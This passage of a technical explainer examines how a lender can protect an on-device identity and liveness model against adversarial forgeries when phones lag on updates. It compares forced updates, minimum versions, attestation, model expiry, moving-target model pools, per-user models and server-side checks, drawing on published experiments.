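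Training several versions in advance is practical, at least for small models, since Ding and colleagues' method leaves dozens of unused candidates that could serve as spares. But a spare needs new tests whenever the lender releases another version, because attackers can learn from that version too. This includes the faulty version, even if it was in use for only a few days. In the earlier example with four builds and six retired versions, the faulty version would be the seventh, and checking the spare's four builds against the 28 retired builds would take 4 × 28 = 112 comparisons.

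The spare may also have the same fault. If version 8 rejects customers with poor cameras because the training photos came from good cameras, version 9 will probably reject them too. Training the spare on different data would help, but the lender would have to measure its accuracy on the customers version 7 handled correctly, as well as its average accuracy. A spare that has waited for months may also miss newer kinds of forgery.

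Releasing version 8 to a few customers first would catch some faults before most people received it, and Google Play offers staged releases for apps with AI packs. But an attacker might be among those first customers, and the extraction time *E* would then run from the start of the trial. If the trial lasts a week and attackers need 10 days, a phone that gets the model right after the trial is protected for only three days. Testing inside the company avoids this problem but covers fewer kinds of phone and customer.

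Keeping the spare off phones also means that phones with a faulty version 8 have to wait for version 9, and the slowest may wait for months. If the lender put a readable spare in the app to avoid the wait, attackers could extract it along with the current model. In principle, the lender could include an encrypted spare and keep the key on its server until it needed the spare. Connected phones could then switch after downloading the key, which is only a few bytes. Attackers could also get the key at that point, so the spare would be secret only until its first use. Phones that stayed offline would continue to run version 8.

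## What can an operator do about devices that stay behind?

The lender can deliver new models faster, refuse results from old versions, give each phone a different model, or make the decision on its own server. The most effective measures against a loan applicant who owns the phone require a connection. Measures that work offline mainly stop the shop's customer, who can only show the camera a forged card.

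| Measure | Stops the shop's customer? | Stops the phone's owner? | Works offline? | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model delivery | On phones that update | No | No | Nobody |
| Forced update | On connected phones | Only if they can't alter the app | No | People whose phones can't install the update |
| Minimum version | If the shop's app contacts the server | Only if they can't fake the version | No | People with old versions |
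| Attestation | No | Makes faking harder | No | People with modified or unsupported phones |
| Expiry date | Yes, once the model expires | Only if they can't alter the app or clock | Yes, until it expires | People offline for too long |
| Models made on the phone | Partly | No | Yes | People with phones too weak to train models |
| Different model for each user | Partly | No | Yes | Everyone, through slightly lower accuracy |
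| Decision on a server | Mostly | Mostly | No | People without a connection, or who want to keep images private |

The evidence on attestation comes from platform documentation about apps and operating systems. Experiments have directly tested the designs that vary the model, but not on phones in use. The calculations for updates and expiry dates extend the earlier exposure formula and are not measurements.

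### Getting the new model onto phones sooner

An operator that delivers the model separately from the app and the operating system doesn't have to wait for either to update. Apple's asset packs and downloads from the lender's own server allow this, but Google Play's AI packs don't. The app should also check for a new model at the start of every loan application, since the device's owner may rarely open the app at other times.

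A forced update goes further and blocks the app until it has the latest version. Many online PlayStation games require this, which may partly explain why the console's applications update so quickly.

If every phone has to fetch the current model before a check, update lag is effectively zero when the check runs. If extraction takes 10 days and the model rotates weekly, no connected phone would use a broken version. With monthly rotation, attackers would still have a working attack for 20 days in every 30, so an operator that forces updates also needs to release new models frequently.

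Forcing a new model on people is less disruptive than forcing a new app release, as long as the model keeps its structure and still runs on older phones. A model of several gigabytes would be hard to force on anyone, because they might have to wait half an hour before they could apply.

The lender also has to decide what happens when the download fails. It can safely refuse a loan applicant, who needs a connection to apply anyway and may have blocked the download on purpose. An exception is easier to justify for a shop with a poor connection, since the customer usually can't control the shop's network.

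A staged rollout, which tries a release on a few phones first, does the opposite of a forced update, because most phones get the new version late on purpose. Suppose 1% of phones can install a new model on day 0, another 9% on day 2, another 40% on day 4 and the rest on day 7. The average added delay is

0.09 × 2 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.50 × 7 ≈ 5.3 days.

In the earlier example fleet, 60% of phones install each version after 2 days, 25% after 20 days and 15% never. With weekly rotation and *E* = 10, the phones that update after 2 days are never exposed. This rollout would leave those phones exposed 61% of the time on average, assuming that attackers get the model on day 0 and each phone stays in the same group. The exposed share of the whole fleet would rise from 40% to 77%.

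A shorter trial costs much less. The prompt phones' models are at most *D* + *T* = 9 days old, so the lender can delay each release by

*E* − *D* − *T* = 1 day

without exposing them. One day should be enough to notice that the app crashes, but probably not that the model wrongly rejects a small group of customers.

### Refusing old versions at the server

The lender's server can refuse results from any version below a minimum, which might have stopped the 2017 attack through Instagram's outdated app.

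A minimum version protects the shop only if its app contacts the server before the shop accepts the card. But the lender can change the minimum at any time, so it can keep accepting an old version until there is evidence that attackers have broken it.

The number of people the lender turns away depends on how old a version it accepts. If its customers updated like Chrome users on Android, refusing versions more than 30 days behind would initially reject 22% of requests. A limit of 300 days would reject 6%. Some of the people refused would then update, but others couldn't.

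A minimum version stops honest customers and careless fraudsters, but not an applicant who fakes the version number.

### Checking that the phone is telling the truth

Attestation is a signed statement from a device's hardware or platform about the software it is running. Play Integrity is Google's attestation service for Android apps. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, a phone running Android 13 or later currently needs a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's version of Android to get the "device" verdict. The "strong" verdict also requires security updates from the last year on all partitions, the separate sections of storage that hold parts of the system.

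The Android Developers Blog (2024) announced the one-year rule in December. All apps moved to the new verdicts in May 2025, according to the Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*. Hardware-backed checks used to be optional for developers, but Android Authority reports that they are now part of the baseline.

The rule is a poor test of whether a phone has the lender's newest model. It checks the age of the system's security updates, so a phone that passes could still be running the app's base model. The one-year limit is also far too long if attackers need only 10 days to break a version. And the rule doesn't apply to Android 12 or older, which 31.8% of devices were running in October 2026.

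A more useful requirement is that, on Android 13 and later, Google Play must have installed or updated any app that uses the service, according to Android Enterprise Community. This should catch an applicant who deletes the app and installs an old package from another source, but not one who got the app from Google Play last year and has refused updates since. To catch both, the lender also needs a trustworthy version number.

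Apple's equivalent is App Attest, which helps a server check that it is communicating with an unmodified app on genuine Apple hardware. The app creates a key tied to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the device's processor. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes how the server then sends a challenge, verifies the app's attestation and keeps the public key. The server can later use that key to verify signed messages, called assertions, when the app does something important.

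The lender could ask for an assertion with every loan application, covering a fresh challenge, the photo, the result and a hash of the model file. If the applicant changed the model hash or the result after the app signed them, the signature would no longer match. An unmodified app that loaded an old model would report the old model's hash, and the server could refuse it.

App Attest doesn't fully protect against someone who controls the whole phone. Apple warns that it can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system, and recommends using it as one part of a risk assessment. Apple's 2026 developer session *Secure your apps with App Attest* also covers a fraud metric and new signals in iOS 27.

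Attestation doesn't stop the shop's customer, because an unmodified phone can pass every check and still accept a forged card. It also excludes some honest people, such as those who have installed their own version of Android or whose manufacturer stopped updating their phone more than a year ago. Phones without Google Play services can't use Google's service, but Germany's interior ministry (BMI) notes in its guidelines for identity wallets that key attestation, which is also hardware-backed, could support them.

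*You can now check whether a device has a recent security update* quotes Google's announcement, which recommends a fallback for users who can't get the strong verdict. App Attest needs one too, because some devices don't support it. SwiftRocks' *App Attest*, a developer's guide, warns that someone with a jailbroken iPhone (one whose owner has removed Apple's restrictions) can easily pretend that the phone doesn't support App Attest. So the fallback has to be at least as hard to fool as the normal route. The lender could examine the photo on its server or ask the applicant to visit a branch.

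### Models that expire

An expiry date is the only one of these refusals that works on a phone with no connection. The lender puts a signed date in the model file, and the app stops using the model after that date. If each model expires 30 days after release and attackers need 10 days to develop an attack, they can use each attack for at most 20 days.

The harm falls on people who are offline. If a shop's phone installs a model on its release day and then loses its connection for 31 days, the shop can't check cards on the last day, even though nobody has attacked it.

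The table shows the long-run effect of different limits for the example fleet with weekly rotation and *E* = 10. The last column shows how long a phone that normally updates after 2 days could stay offline before its model expired.

| Expiry after release | Safe phones | Exposed phones | Phones without a working model | Time offline before expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 0% | No limit |
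| 90 days | 60% | 25% | 15% | 81 to 88 days |
| 30 days | 60% | 25% | 15% | 21 to 28 days |
| 10 days | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1 to 8 days |

Expiry stops exposed phones from running the check, but it doesn't make any more phones safe. A 10-day limit removes all exposure, but phones that update after 20 days receive every model after it has expired. The 30-day and 90-day limits have the same long-run effect, so the choice between them depends on whether the lender cares more about 60 more days of exposure or about people who are offline for a month or two.

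The limit also has to suit the release schedule. With monthly rotation and a 30-day limit, a phone that always updates 2 days late would have no working model for 2 days every month. To avoid this, the limit must be at least *D* + *T*, or 32 days. If the lender missed a release, models would expire across the whole fleet. It could prevent that by sending connected phones a short signed message that extends the expiry date.

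Expiry mainly protects the shop, because the owner can try to get around the limit by setting the phone's clock back or altering the app to ignore the date.

Expiry also suits some models better than others. If a liveness check expires, the lender can verify the applicant another way. But someone whose spam filter expires may have no filter, which is probably worse than one that some spammers can evade.

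### Phones that make their own models

Phones could also change their models without waiting for the operator. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) describes such a system for devices like driver-assistance cameras. The system is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what this approach requires.

The device starts with the manufacturer's model, which attackers may already have. It adds random noise to each weight and retrains the model on a stored copy of the training data until its accuracy stops improving. It repeats this to make 20 different models. For each new picture, the device uses the answer that most of them give. If they disagree, it can also warn the user of a possible attack. Whenever the device is idle, it can make new models to replace the oldest ones.

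Song and colleagues found that attacks computed on the manufacturer's model fooled a single newly trained model about 7% of the time on handwritten digits and road signs, and 17% on everyday objects. When the device used 20 models made by adding noise, it correctly classified up to 98% of the attack images of objects and road signs. But at the strictest warning setting, it also flagged more than 20% of ordinary pictures of objects as attacks.

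Making 20 road-sign models took 45 minutes on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer with a graphics processor and 16 GB of memory. The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers limited the board to 30 watts, so 45 minutes would use up to 22.5 watt-hours, slightly more than a typical 5,000 mAh phone battery holds. A newer phone chip would need less energy for the same work, but a liveness model would need larger pictures.

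Running 20 models on every picture is also slow. The researchers instead ran three first and added others only if the models didn't agree enough. This used an average of 3 to 8 models per picture, depending on the setting.

The training data may be a bigger obstacle for the lender. Each phone needs a copy of the data, and the lender can't send photos of thousands of customers' faces and identity cards to everyone who installs the app. It would have to use artificial images or photos of people who had agreed to this. It also couldn't test the model that each phone produced, so it might not notice if some rejected honest customers.

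Song and colleagues assume that attackers have no physical access to the device. Their design could therefore help a shop, even an offline one, but it could not stop a loan applicant who copies the models from their own phone.

### Tests against stronger attacks

The 7% to 17% figures are probably too low for a determined attacker. The attacks in that experiment used the smallest change that would fool the original model, and Song and colleagues found that larger changes transferred more often. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on one model still fooled a retrained copy about 56% to 70% of the time, depending on the strength of the attack. The two experiments used different models and pictures, so the results aren't directly comparable.

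Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four defences that change their models. One of them, DeepMTD, makes its models the same way as the system by Song and colleagues. The attackers trained several kinds of model themselves, looked for altered malware that fooled at least three-quarters of them, and then tried it on the target.

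DeepMTD did badly against every type of attack. In most cases, attackers who had the training data but not the defence's own models evaded the four defences at least 55% of the time on one set of Android apps. On another set, they often succeeded more than 80% of the time. They had less success on Windows programs, where they could make fewer changes. This matters to the lender because a phone that trains its own models has to store the training data. The rates may be different for photographs, because malware detectors look for features that are either present or absent.

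*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) used a pool of 10 models, some of them trained on attack images, and replaced all 10 after 1,000 queries. A separate detector sent suspicious images to the models trained on attacks and ordinary images to the others, and the system used the most confident answer. In tests on images of everyday objects, it correctly classified 45% of images from one strong attack, compared with 1% for an undefended model. Its accuracy on ordinary images was almost unchanged.

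Replacing the pool did not reliably stop old attacks. Amich and colleagues took attacks that had fooled the first pool and tried them on later ones. On handwritten digits, 87% of the attacks failed, but on everyday objects only 21% did.

The query limit doesn't suit a phone either. A shop that checked 20 cards a day would take 50 days to reach 1,000 queries, and a loan applicant might never reach it. The lender could replace the pool on a fixed date instead, but would have to deliver 10 new models to each phone, with the usual lag, or have the phone train them. Storage wouldn't be a problem for small models, as 10 models of the median size in Android apps would take about 4 MB.

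Amich and colleagues gave their white-box attackers access only to the original model, whereas a phone's owner could copy the whole pool of models. Rashid and Such found the first version of Morphence harder to evade than DeepMTD, but attackers could still evade it by sending repeated queries, and could work out roughly when it would change its models. Rashid and Such recommend changing models independently of what users do.

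Work on model pools has continued in areas other than phones. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) combines the answers of several models to detect false readings in a power grid.

### A different model for every user

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, VeilNN, is closer to what the lender could use. The operator makes a different version of the model for each user, so the phone doesn't have to train anything. VeilNN adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out, slightly changes the weights, and splits or merges layers. These changes lowered accuracy by about 3% on average at the recommended settings.

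In one test, attacks computed on one user's model worked on other users' models 46% of the time. Across five attack methods, the average was 51%. If the attacker had the original model, the rate rose to 80%, so the lender would have to keep the original off every phone.

Giving each phone its own version of the model helps protect phones that never update, because their models still differ from the attacker's copy. Purely as an illustration, if every phone had its own version and none ever updated, about half of attacks would succeed across the fleet. Weekly rotation leaves 40% of the example fleet exposed, before counting attacks that transfer to the other phones. The lender could combine separate versions with weekly rotation.

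Each attacker in that test started with a single model. Someone who installed the app on several phones could look for one card image that fooled all their copies, and it would probably fool more of the other copies than an image made using one model. Zhang and colleagues change the layers partly because attackers might compare copies to reconstruct the original. An applicant needs neither method, because they can attack the copy on their own phone.

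The lender would also need its own way to deliver the models. Google Play can send different models to different groups of devices, but it doesn't offer a separate model for each customer.

### Making the decision on a server

The lender can avoid most of the update problem by having the phone send the photo to a server, which runs the current model and makes the decision. Applicants then gain nothing by keeping an old version on their phones. The same approach also protects a shop that has a network connection.

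The server should not run the same model as the phone, or even a full-size version of it, because tests by Hao and colleagues suggest that many attacks on the phone's copy would also work on the server.

An attacker can still learn about a hidden model by trying different inputs. Rashid and Such evaded most of the malware defences they tested in fewer than 150 queries, although they note that images may need many more. The lender can limit attempts and look for a series of nearly identical photos, which it couldn't do if the applicant were testing a copy offline.

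How much privacy users lose when a check moves to a server depends on what the model examines. A loan applicant may already have to send the lender a picture of their identity card, so checking it on a server reveals little more. A filter that looks for nude images would have to send private pictures to the operator, which running the model on the phone was meant to avoid. Server checks also make the user wait for a reply, and they don't work without a connection.

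The lender could limit these drawbacks by sending only some checks to the server. Phones with a current model and a valid attestation could run the check locally, while the server handled old versions, unsupported phones and large loans. People with old phones could still apply, but they would give up more privacy than people with new ones. A shop with an old model and no connection would have to check the card by hand.
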